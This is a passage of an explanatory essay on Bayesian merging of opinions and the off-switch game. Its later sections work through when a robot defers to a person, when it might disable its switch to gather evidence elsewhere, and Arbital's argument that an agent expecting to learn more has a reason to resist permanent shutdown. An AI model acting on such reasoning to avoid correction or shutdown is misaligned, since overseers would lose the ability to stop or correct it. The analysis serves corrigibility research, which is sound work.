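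Two learners can also merge with each other while neither merges fully with the truth. QuantEcon's lecture follows a sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.11 for heads and an optimist who starts with 0.89. Both have smooth priors, which give no single bias a positive probability. In one simulated run with a bias of 0.65, the distance between them fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. The average distance after 10,000 tosses is 0.058. Yet each remains at distance 1 from someone who knows the bias, for the same reason that the first Ann remains at distance 1 from Bob.

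### Why the forecasts converge

The usual proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two priors gave to the record so far:

Z(n) = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations)

Under P, the expected value of Z(n+1) after n observations is Z(n), so the ratio is a martingale. Absolute continuity guarantees that there is also a ratio Z for the infinite record, and that Z(n) is P's expectation of Z after n observations. With Bob as Q and the second Ann as P, Z is 20 if the long-run share of heads is 0.7 and 0 otherwise. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, Z(100) is about 6.3.

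The distance between the forecasts can then be written as

d(n) = (P's expected value of |Z − Z(n)|, given the first n observations) / (2 × Z(n))

As the record grows, it determines Z more and more closely, so the numerator tends to zero. The fraction then tends to zero too, unless the denominator also does, and Q gives probability zero to the records on which that happens. For the first Ann, the argument fails earlier, because the ratio of Bob's probability to hers has no finite Z to approach. On the records that Bob expects, it grows without limit, from about 9 after 100 tosses to 87 after 10,000.

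The two learners' beliefs need not merge steadily. A learner can expect its distance from another learner to rise after new evidence, even though it can never expect its own variance to rise. In a small example from QuantEcon, one learner gives five possibilities a probability of 1/5 each, and another gives them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The distance between them is 0.2. Both then learn whether the truth is among the first two possibilities or the last three. The first learner expects this news to raise the distance to 0.3, and the second expects it to rise to 0.233. A further observation that reveals the truth brings the distance to zero.

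### Bets that both sides welcome

The economists Miller and Sanchirico (1996) found the usual proof elegant but unintuitive, and gave another based on betting in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. Suppose Carol is sure that the coin is fair, while Bob is still sure that its chance of heads is 0.7. They agree that Carol will pay Bob $4 if the next toss is heads and Bob will pay Carol $6 if it is tails. Carol expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = $1. Bob also expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = $1. If they repeat the bet at every toss, then by the law of large numbers each is certain of winning an average of $1 per toss in the long run. "Bob comes out ahead on average" therefore has probability one for Bob and zero for Carol, which absolute continuity forbids.

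The general proof assumes only that the two learners keep disagreeing by at least some fixed amount ε about events that a finite number of observations will settle. Miller and Sanchirico showed how to turn each such disagreement into a bet from which both learners expect to gain a dollar, with stakes of at most 2/ε, and how to choose bets that do not overlap in time. If the disagreement lasts, the priors flatly contradict each other about who will profit, so learners whose priors do not contradict each other in this way must eventually stop disagreeing by ε or more about such events.

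Miller and Sanchirico took their proof as a reason to trust the theorem less, because it shows how much agreement absolute continuity assumes. The learners have to agree beforehand about the long-run result of every bet that anyone could devise. Carol's prior, for example, rules out every long-run share of heads except one half, even though it looks neutral because it gives every sequence of ten tosses the same probability.

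They also describe a prior as a tree with a forecast for the next observation at every branching point. Conditionalization only identifies which branch the learner is now on. If two people filled in their trees independently, nothing would make the forecasts far out on one tree resemble those on the other.

### Agreement or polarization

Evidence that two learners share can also make them disagree more. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives an example with a single coin toss. Two people give a claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both think that the coin is fair and independent of G. They therefore both give probability one half to the statement "either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". Once they see the coin land heads, the statement is true exactly if G is, so their probabilities for it become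 0.1 and 0.9. Neither has made a mistake. In general, evidence moves two people's probabilities for a statement further apart when the person who doubts the statement more takes the evidence to count against it and the other takes it to count in favour.

Such a split can happen even as the learners' beliefs grow closer overall. In another example from the same paper, news about two primary elections cuts the total variation distance between two pollsters' beliefs from 0.63 to 0.33. The same news lowers one pollster's probability that the first party will win from 0.46 to 0.33 and raises the other's from 0.58 to 0.67.

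Nielsen and Stewart proved a result about endless evidence that they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any prior P splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part that gives probability one to something to which Q gives probability zero. If the first part has weight δ, then P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarizing, where polarizing means that d(n) tends to 1. P gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as d(n) settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth. The law assumes that every finite record possible under P is also possible under Q, and that the evidence is complete, meaning that the endless record settles every question the learners have opinions about. It implies that a learner can be certain of merging only if its prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other learner's, which Kalai and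 Lehrer had shown in 1994.

The second Ann has a δ of 0.05 with respect to Bob. Bob is certain that their forecasts will merge, while she gives this a 5% chance and gives a 95% chance that they will polarize. The distance is her probability that the bias isn't 0.7. That probability is a martingale, so she expects the distance to average 0.95 after any number of tosses. Both forecasts are coherent, but Bob's is correct only if he is right about the coin.

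Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. It is not obvious whose prior a learner's own should be absolutely continuous with, and in large enough spaces no single prior dominates all the others. They add that the condition is a poor measure of closeness, because it fails if one learner gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, yet it can hold when they give the event 0.01 and 0.99. The first point seems right. The second is much weaker under their own law, since a failure that covers only a millionth of P's probability lowers P's confidence in merging by only a millionth.

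### Half-heard answers

So far both learners have known exactly what they observed. Suppose instead that the assistant from the hotel case hears Alice over a bad line and becomes only 90% sure that she said "yes". It can then use a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which averages the beliefs it would hold after each answer, weighted by its new probabilities for those answers. This gives 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.90.

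Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, proved that opinions still merge under Jeffrey's rule if the evidence is uncertain but "solid". With solid evidence, two listeners on the bad line end with the same 90% probability of a "yes", whatever they expected Alice to say. The result does not hold in general for "fluid" evidence, which only shifts each listener's own odds, so the new probability of a "yes" still depends on the old one. Huttegger concluded that we should expect sustained rational disagreement in many such situations.

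*Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, by Stewart and Nielsen, sets out extra conditions that the theorem needs even for solid evidence. One is that each learner's future probabilities for the evidence average out to its present ones. An agent that conditionalizes has this martingale property automatically, but one that updates by Jeffrey's rule may not. The paper also extends the result from pairs of learners to sets of priors, provided that the set consists of mixtures of finitely many priors and its members all agree on which events have probability zero. A set of priors can represent a committee of overseers or a single agent that cannot settle on one prior.

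### Judging forecasters without a shared model

Absolute continuity compares two complete priors, which an outsider can rarely inspect. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, replaced it with a betting game. At each step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future, and a sceptic bets against each of them separately, at that forecaster's odds and from a starting capital of 1. Vovk proved that the sceptic can bet so that either the forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's capital grows without limit against at least one forecaster, which discredits that forecaster. The proof does not assume that any probability model generated the data, and the forecasters need not agree about which events are impossible.

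The strategy places bets whenever the forecasts are far enough apart. With Bob's and Carol's forecasts for a single toss, it multiplies the geometric mean of the sceptic's two capitals by 1.022, whether the coin lands heads or tails. After a hundred tosses that mean is about 8.4, so at least one of the two capitals has grown by at least that factor. Vovk points out that the theorem shares the original's weakness of giving no rate of convergence. The more precise results of this kind cover only forecasts one step ahead.

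An overseer who sees only an agent's reported forecasts faces a related problem, because the agent might not report what it believes. Pomatto and colleagues studied a tester who commits in advance to which records will count against each opinion an expert might announce. An honest expert must be likely to pass, according to the expert's own probabilities. If experts may announce any finitely additive opinion, someone who knows nothing can choose announcements at random in a way that will probably pass, whatever the data turn out to be. If experts may announce only opinions for which the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion holds, there is a test that no such random strategy can beat on every record.

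### An assistant and its overseer

The following case is inferred from the theorem but is not part of it. Ruth oversees Alice's booking assistant. Ruth and the assistant both see every answer Alice gives and every booking she makes, and both consider the three hypotheses used earlier: that Alice wants quiet, or that she wants a low price for one of two motives that predict the same behaviour.

| | Quiet | Saving money | Small bills for the employer |
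|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant at the start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ruth at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Assistant, if the record points to a low price | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ruth, if the record points to a low price | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At first, the assistant and Ruth disagree about what Alice will do. If her answers are right 80% of the time, the assistant gives a probability of 0.56 that she will say she prefers quiet, and Ruth gives 0.32. Each gives some probability to every pattern of behaviour that the other considers possible, so absolute continuity holds in both directions for her behaviour. Both can be certain that their forecasts of her behaviour will merge.

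As before, no observation can change the odds between the two motives, so the assistant stays at 3:1 in favor of saving money and Ruth stays at 1:3. If Alice wants quiet, their disagreement hardly matters, because both will come to dismiss the two low-price hypotheses. If she wants a low price, their probabilities for each motive end up 0.5 apart, however long they watch. The assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that she wants a low price, and Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance, so the assistant expects a final disagreement about Alice's values of 0.2 on average and Ruth expects 0.4.

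A gap that settles at 0.5 does not contradict the Consensus-or-Polarization Law, because the evidence about Alice's motive is incomplete. The gap also does not give Ruth and the assistant an endless series of bets, because no booking would ever show who had won. For the same reason, Vovk's sceptic could not discredit either of them on this question.

How much the assistant can expect to learn from Ruth depends on what it thinks her prior is based on. Suppose it knows her prior and regards it as just a different starting point. Because the assistant has seen everything she has seen, it can work out her answer to any question about Alice. Its expected information gain from consulting her is therefore zero from the first day, whether the question is about Alice's behaviour or her motives.

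Now suppose the assistant does not know Ruth's odds and thinks they draw on conversations with Alice that it never heard. It expects Ruth to name the right motive 80% of the time. Once it is sure that Alice wants a low price, asking Ruth why gives it an expected 0.21 bits of information, and further bookings cannot reduce that gain. But Ruth's opinion on whether Alice prefers quiet becomes less informative as the shared record settles that question.

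The difference matters if a hotel offers the cash refund that the employer would not see. Say that accepting it is worth +1 if Alice wants to save money and −1 if she wants to keep her employer's bills low. At odds of 3:1 in favor of saving money, the assistant expects accepting to be worth 0.5. At odds of 1:3, Ruth expects it to be worth −0.5 and would refuse. If the assistant attributes Ruth's odds only to a different starting point, letting her decide loses 0.5 by its own estimate, and it can predict that further shared observation will not reduce that loss. If it does not yet know Ruth's view and expects her to be right about the motive 80% of the time, letting her decide is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 it expects from accepting the refund without asking her.

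## A robot that may book a hotel or ask first

The assistant expects to gain 0.05 by letting Ruth decide about the refund. This gain is its value of deferring, written Δ, which is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the best choice the agent could make alone now. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this quantity for a robot with an off switch.

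They wanted to test an informal argument about whether machines would resist shutdown. Some had said that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Others answered that almost any goal gives it a reason, since, as co-author Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An earlier model by Nate Soares and co-authors (2015) had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

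### Three moves

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot aims to maximize the person's utility and is considering one action. The person knows how much utility the action would bring her, U, which may be negative. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three options.

| Robot's move | What happens next | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act | It carries out the action without asking, disabling the switch if necessary | U |
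| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Defer | It proposes the action, and the person either allows it or switches the robot off | U if she allows it, 0 if she does not |

A rational person allows the action whenever U is zero or more. Writing E for the expected value under the robot's present beliefs, this gives

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero. If the robot would otherwise have acted, asking makes a difference only when U is negative, by preventing a loss. If the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, asking makes a difference only when U is positive, by securing a gain. Δ is the smaller of the expected loss prevented and the expected gain secured.

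Russell later illustrated the game with a hotel booking. In the version in Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the robot is considering booking an expensive hotel for a woman also called Alice. It believes the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking outright has an expected utility of 10. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. This equals the expected loss that her refusal would prevent, since there is a 40% chance that she would refuse, and the hotel would then be worth −20 on average.

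Neth also considers a more confident robot, which places the utility between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Deferring is still better, but Δ has shrunk to 0.5.

Both results require Alice's answer to depend on U. If she approved 60% of proposals at random, deferring in the first case would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking outright. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch flipped at random to a lightning strike. A robot gains nothing by leaving itself open to lightning, because lightning carries no information about what people want.

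### More uncertainty, more reason to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then assumed that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a rational person, their result comes to

Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. The table gives some values.

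| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Δ if the mean is 10 | Δ if the mean is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 3.96 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 7.63 | 1.27 |

Δ rises with the standard deviation and falls symmetrically as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. When the robot expects the action to do harm, its alternative to asking is to switch itself off.

A designer could raise Δ by keeping the robot permanently unsure, but excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who sells robots to customers with varying utilities. Each customer gives her robot a noisy estimate of her own utility, and the designer can make the robot treat these estimates as noisier than they are. The robot serves its customers best when its uncertainty is exactly what correct updating would produce. Beyond that point the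 average utility falls, and it falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a very unsure robot is bad at picking what to propose. The researchers advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. A robot with accurate uncertainty can still expect that uncertainty to shrink as evidence comes in.

### A person who makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person. It loses nothing by deferring if she is perfectly rational, but any chance that she makes a mistake makes Δ negative. (In the 2016 text, the formula for this case has positive and negative U swapped, but the conclusion is correct.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain enough about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it should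 not offer the toddler an off switch.

They modelled milder mistakes with a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. Her probability of allowing the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more errors. With β = 10, for example, she would wrongly refuse a hotel worth 10 to her 27% of the time, and one worth 40 only 2% of the time. If the robot's belief is normal, then

Δ = σ² × (average slope of her approval probability) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

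The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. In the hotel case with random approvals, it is 10 × 0.4 = 4, the gap between 10 and 6. The first term compensates for this loss. It is large when the robot is unsure and her approval depends strongly on U. As β grows, her choices depend less on U, so this term shrinks.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any belief about U and any way the person's choice might depend on U, because normal beliefs and this error formula are often unnatural assumptions. Russell's hotel example, for instance, has uniform utilities. If Alice errs with β = 10, Δ falls from 8 to about 6.5 in the first case, and the robot still asks. In the second case, Δ falls from 0.5 to about −0.5, and the robot books without asking.

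### Good's theorem on free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument for a rational person "exactly analogous" to a theorem in decision theory. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967 in a three-page note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Good proved that an agent which can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it. For an observation with possible results e and a set of available actions a,

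sum over e of P(e) × (best expected utility of any a, given e) ≥ best expected utility of any a now

The agent can choose a different action after each result on the left-hand side, but must choose one action for all results on the right-hand side. It could also choose the same action every time on the left, so the left-hand side can't be smaller. The two sides are equal only if a single action would be best whatever the result.

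Several people had reached the idea earlier. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, as Torsell's paper points out. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge* along with a geometric proof. If one plots the expected utility of the best available action against the agent's belief, the graph is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a convex graph over several possible beliefs is at least its height at the average belief. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of the beliefs the agent might hold after an observation is its present belief, so it can expect its best available action to be worth at least as much after the observation as before.

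Skyrms also lists the theorem's assumptions. The agent must be certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best action. The observation must also leave the situation unchanged. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello violates this condition when he lights a match he is supposed to keep dry to check that it is dry, which uses it up.

Alice's answer resembles a free observation that reveals whether U is positive. Neth points out that a robot that defers, unlike one that only observes, gives up the right to overrule her answer. This doesn't matter as long as her answers are always right.

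### Why Δ can only fall on average

Good's theorem also determines what the robot can expect about Δ itself. Suppose that before choosing, the robot can read Alice's old hotel reviews. Let S be what it finds there and Δ′ the value of deferring once it has read them:

Δ′ = E[max(U, 0) | S] − max(E[U | S], 0)

The first term is the robot's updated estimate of a fixed quantity, the utility Alice would get if she made the choice. Like any such estimate, it is a martingale, so the robot expects it to stay at E[max(U, 0)] on average.

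The second term behaves differently. The robot's estimate of U is also a martingale, but the subtracted term is the larger of that estimate and zero. As a function of the estimate, this is flat below zero and slopes upwards above it, so it is convex. By Jensen's inequality its expected value after the reviews is at least its present value. Because the robot subtracts a quantity that can only rise in expectation from one that stays level,

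expected Δ′ ≤ Δ

This makes Δ a supermartingale, like the variance of a belief. The amount by which the subtracted term rises has a meaning of its own. It is the expected utility of reading the reviews and then choosing alone, minus that of choosing alone now, which is the value that Good's theorem gives to the reviews. Therefore

Δ now = value of the robot's own coming observation + expected Δ afterwards

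Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a single round and did not state either result, but both follow from their definition of Δ by the steps above. The second is a special case of the pairing of uncertainty with information that Frankel and Kamenica proved in general. This is because, when the person is rational, Δ is the utility the robot expects to lose by choosing without knowing U.

The derivation assumes only that Alice's chance of approving depends on U alone and that the robot conditionalizes, so it holds even if she is not rational. But if she makes mistakes, Δ can fall below zero, so the robot may forecast that it will soon do better without her.

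### The two hotels after a look at the reviews

Suppose in the first case the robot learns from the reviews whether the hotel is worth more than 10 to Alice. If it is, its utility lies between 10 and 60, so the robot books it without needing to ask, and Δ is zero. If it is not, its utility lies between −40 and 10, with an average of −15, so a robot choosing alone would not book. But there is still a 20% chance that the utility is positive, in which case it averages 5, so Δ is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The two results are equally likely, so the expected Δ is 0.5.

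The remaining 7.5 of the original 8 is the value of the reviews. A robot that reads them and then chooses alone gets 35 on average if they are good and zero if they are bad, so its expected value is 17.5, compared with 10 without the reviews.

In the second case, the reviews show whether the hotel is worth more than 20. There is a 30% chance that it isn't. Its utility would then lie between −10 and 20 and average 5, so the robot would still book if it had to choose alone. Since neither result would change that decision, the reviews are worth nothing to the robot, and the expected Δ stays at 0.5.

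| | Utility from −40 to 60 | Utility from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviews reveal | Whether it exceeds 10 | Whether it exceeds 20 |
| Δ before reading | 8 | 0.5 |
| Δ after good news | 0 | 0 |
| Δ after bad news | 1 | 1.67 |
| Expected Δ after reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the reviews | 7.5 | 0 |
| Variance of U before reading | 833 | 833 |
| Expected variance after reading | 208 | 308 |

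The last two rows show the difference between forecasting more certainty about Alice and forecasting a change in the reason to defer to her, which are easy to confuse. In both cases the robot can expect to become much more certain about Alice, since the expected variance falls by more than half. In the second case, however, its average reason to defer stays the same. The robot can learn much from the reviews about how much she would like the hotel, but too little about whether she would dislike it, which is the only reason her approval matters. Bad news from the reviews could change the robot's choice only if they singled out hotels worth less than some figure below 10.

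Bad news in the second case also raises Δ, from 0.5 to 1.67. The robot now has more than three times as much reason to ask, because the chance that booking would be a mistake has risen from one in ten to one in three. This happens even though the robot is more certain of U by the usual measure, the variance having dropped to 75.

If the robot makes many observations in a row, the identity applies to each one, and the intermediate values of Δ cancel, as the entropies did for the assistant that kept asking questions. The total expected value of everything the robot could find out for itself before booking the first hotel is therefore at most 8. It reaches 8 only if the robot's own evidence eventually leaves Alice nothing to correct.

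In the game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's use of the switch is the only source of information about U. They named this as a limitation, warning that with other sources available, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it could elsewhere and then decide. The identity helps to measure the loss from that plan. In the first hotel case, the plan is worth 17.5, while deferring at once is worth 18. The difference is the expected Δ after reading, which cannot be negative when Alice is rational. As long as asking her is free and she does not make mistakes, no other source can make acting without her better than asking her.

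### When asking costs something

Asking Alice takes up her attention. Wheeler reports a piece of Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden downside to learning, which the agent should weigh against the better choice that learning would allow. Hadfield-Menell similarly said in a 2021 interview with the AI researcher Filan that working out what one wants takes time and can cause psychological strain, so the best arrangement between a person and a machine would leave some of the person's values unidentified.

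Suppose each question costs 0.8 and the reviews are still free. The table compares the robot's plans in the first hotel case at this and three other question costs. Booking without reading or asking would be worth 10 at all four.

| Cost of asking | Ask now | Read, then choose alone | Read, and ask only after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| 0.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
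| 2 | 16 | 17.5 | 17 |

If asking Alice reduces the payoff by 0.8, deferring to her now is worth 18 − 0.8 = 17.2, less than the 17.5 from reading the reviews and choosing alone. The best plan is to read the reviews first and ask Alice only if they are bad. Asking then adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The reviews are bad half the time, so this plan is worth 17.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 17.6.

The advantage of waiting over asking now has a simple general form:

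gain from waiting = expected value of max(0, cost of asking − Δ′)

When the later Δ is below the cost of asking, the robot skips the question and saves the difference. Here it saves 0.8 after good news and nothing after bad news, or 0.4 on average, which is the gap between 17.6 and 17.2. The robot should ask at once if it would lose more than 0.4 by waiting for the reviews, for example because someone else might take the room.

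How much the reviews reduce deference depends on the cost of asking. Without reviews, the robot asks Alice whenever a question costs less than 8. With them, it asks half the time if a question costs less than 1, and never if it costs between 1 and 8. In that range, the prospect of learning from the reviews eliminates the question rather than postponing it. The robot expects to settle the matter well enough by itself that Alice's judgement, worth 8 at the start, will never again be worth the cost of asking.

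In the second hotel case, by contrast, reading reviews raises the probability that the robot asks Alice from zero to 30%, without changing the expected Δ. Without reviews, asking would gain 0.5 at a cost of 0.8, so the robot books without asking. If it can read the reviews first, it has a 30% chance of finding bad news, and asking would then gain 1.67. Reading the reviews and asking only after bad news is worth 40.26, compared with 40 for booking at once and 39.7 for asking at once.

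An average is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot will defer, which depends on how the possible later values of Δ are spread around the cost. A robot that would otherwise ask has a reason to wait if some results would push Δ below the cost, and one that would not have asked may end up asking if some results would push Δ above it.

Waiting also differs from disabling the switch. In the first case, with a cost of 0.8, a robot that reads the reviews and can still ask expects 17.6, while one that has cut itself off from Alice expects 17.5. As long as some result would lead the robot to ask Alice, it has a reason to keep that option open, however small its expected Δ. The comparison changes if being switched off would also end the robot's learning.

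### When the decision cannot wait

The formula for Δ doesn't include what the robot expects to believe later. If the robot must book the first hotel today and the reviews arrive tomorrow, its Δ today is 8, even if it is sure that tomorrow it will know exactly what Alice wants. The forecast weakens its reason to ask only if the evidence can arrive before the robot has to choose.

A robot with several choices to make has another reason to ask early, because one answer can help with all of them. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a many-round version of the game that he studied with Smitha Milli. In that version, the robot's uncertainty about the objective falls from round to round, so it behaves differently early on than it does later. A person who knows this may choose to communicate more in the first rounds.

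The hotel numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose Alice makes ten trips to the same town, the first hotel is available each time and is worth the same to her on every trip, and the robot can read her reviews only after the first trip. Asking a question still reduces the total value by 0.8, and a single answer tells the robot whether to book for all ten trips. Asking before the first trip is worth 10 × 18 − 0.8 = 179.2. If the robot instead books the first trip without asking, reads the reviews before the second and asks only after bad news, the expected value is 171.6. It gains 0.4 on average by avoiding the question half the time, but loses 8 on average by making the first booking without Alice's judgement.

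## An agent that expects to learn more if it is not switched off

When Alice refuses a booking in the hotel game, she blocks only that booking. The robot keeps running and can still read her reviews afterwards. But some off switches are permanent, and an agent switched off for good can't learn more about what people want or do anything more for them. So an agent that expects to learn a lot may expect that switching it off would be a loss for the people it serves.

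Eliezer Yudkowsky described this difficulty in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website with explanations of AI alignment and mathematics.

### Three possible gardens

Yudkowsky's example has three candidate reward functions, each with probability one third, and no outcome is close to the best under all three. The agent believes that people know which function is right and would achieve fairly good results according to it if left to themselves.

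Suppose a robot is laying out a plot of land for Alice and knows she wants a vegetable garden, a wildflower meadow or a lawn, but not which. It starts planting vegetables and sees her walking towards the off switch. The robot assumes she wouldn't do this if she wanted vegetables, so it rules them out. Her walk fits the other two options equally well, so the probability of each rises to one half.

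The table uses invented values for the robot's five options. The garden Alice wants is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Half meadow and half lawn is worth 0.55 whichever she wants. If the robot switches off, Alice finishes the plot herself, less skilfully, and the result is worth 0.7.

| Option | If she wants a meadow | If she wants a lawn | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |
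| Plant a meadow | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lay a lawn | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plant half of each | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Switch off and leave it to Alice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Switching off is the best option, worth 0.15 more than the best the robot can do alone. This difference is the value of deferring, Δ. Switching off wins because Alice would be working on the right garden, even though she gardens less well than the robot. In Arbital's general version, the agent prefers to switch off whenever the average value of its best compromise is below the average value of what people would do under each remaining function.

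That condition fails if a compromise is good enough. In Arbital's example, an agent has narrowed the list of possible goals to paperclips and staples, and filling half the universe with each would probably score better than anything people would do. Deferring is easier to justify when the list is long and the goals are very different. If there were a hundred equally likely gardens that could not share a plot, a guess would be worth 0.01, and Alice would only have to do better than that.

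### The option to stay on and learn

Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the agent avoids being switched off, gathers all the evidence it can, and acts on what it has learned. If the evidence would show conclusively what Alice wants, this option is worth 1 in both columns of the table, and the agent that was ready to switch off now has a reason to resist.

The robot's motive to interfere with the switch depends on the switch being final. If Alice could veto one plan at a time, as she can in the hotel game, the robot would propose the meadow, hear her answer and plant the right garden. That is also worth 1, and the robot would have no motive to interfere.

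When switching the agent off is permanent, asking a question isn't enough to remove the conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that retells the argument, describes an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People point out that it is unsure of the colour, so it would do better to let them switch it off. It asks them what the colour is, they tell it "red", and it goes ahead with red paperclips. Its only reason to defer was that they knew the colour and it didn't, so it has no reason to defer once they tell it.

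Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that other sources of information could undermine deference in their game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a further condition for deference, in addition to requiring that the agent's uncertainty be accurate and the person's decisions be informative.

A designer might try to remove the sixth option by making the agent believe that no observation could tell it which function is right. Arbital argues that this would also remove the reason to defer. No single plan is worth more than 0.55 in both cases, so Alice's own garden can be worth 0.7 in both only if she acts differently depending on what she wants. The robot can then learn from her behaviour.

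This argument has a gap, because Alice's behaviour does not have to differ until after the robot has switched off. She might not find out what she wants until she starts digging, so the robot could expect her to do well without being able to learn beforehand what she will do. But the problem would return if the robot could stay on and watch her dig without interfering.

### How accurate the robot expects to be

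The sixth option is only as good as the evidence. Suppose that Alice's sister will tell the robot which garden Alice wants, and that she is right 80% of the time in either case. The robot will then plant whichever garden it considers more likely. After any piece of evidence e, it considers its choice correct with a probability equal to its highest posterior. Its forecast before it sees the evidence is the average of these:

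expected accuracy = sum over e of P(e) × (highest posterior after e)

The sister's two possible answers each have probability 0.5, and each would raise the probability of a different hypothesis to 0.8. The agent therefore expects its highest posterior to be 0.8, although its expected belief in a meadow stays at 0.5.

The right garden is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected value of acting after hearing from the sister equals the robot's expected accuracy, 0.8. Leaving the garden to Alice is worth 0.7, so the robot has a reason to stay on. If the sister were right only 60% of the time, staying on would be worth 0.6, and the robot should switch off.

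Several weak sources together can be as accurate as one strong source. If the robot can consult people who are each right 60% of the time, and whose errors are independent, following the majority of five makes it right about 68% of the time. With seven people this rises to 71%, just enough for the robot to decide against switching off.

The robot's expected accuracy equals the source's reliability here only because the two gardens start out equally likely. If the robot already gave the meadow a 90% probability, a source who is right 80% of the time could not change which garden it favored, so its expected accuracy would be 90% with or without her.

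The identity from the hotel game still holds. With the 80% source, the robot's own observation is worth 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25, and after it the value of deferring will be 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. These add up to the present Δ of 0.15. In the hotel game with a rational Alice, the later Δ could never be negative, because she only approved or refused work that the robot would do. Here it can be negative because she has to do the work herself and does it less well than the robot would.

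### A switch-off request as a warning

The robot inferred from Alice's walk towards the switch only that she did not want vegetables. Thorstad (2026) gives shutdown requests more weight in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that they are credible signals that continuing may be catastrophic, especially if people can also express how worried they are. An agent that updates on such a request may want to shut down even if it would otherwise prefer to continue. Anyone who expects it to resist would have to show that it would be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned about them.

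Even a small chance of disaster can make switching off the better choice. Suppose that staying on carries a 3% chance of a disaster worth −10, and that the robot would otherwise learn exactly what Alice wants. Staying on then has an expected value of 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.67, less than the 0.7 from switching off.

The sixth option weakens Thorstad's argument if the only danger is in what the robot might plant, because the robot could stay on and find out whether the plan is dangerous before deciding. The argument is much stronger if the disaster could happen while the robot is still investigating.

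### Acting as if the evidence had already come in

Arbital goes further and claims that expecting to learn is enough to make the agent behave as though it had already learned. If people can predict that the agent will want to run things without their interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently capable agent can predict this too. According to the article, it should therefore be as willing to accept correction now as an agent that has only its final reward function.

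This resembles the rule that anyone who can predict which way their beliefs will change should change them now. Whether the rule applies depends on the choice the agent faces.

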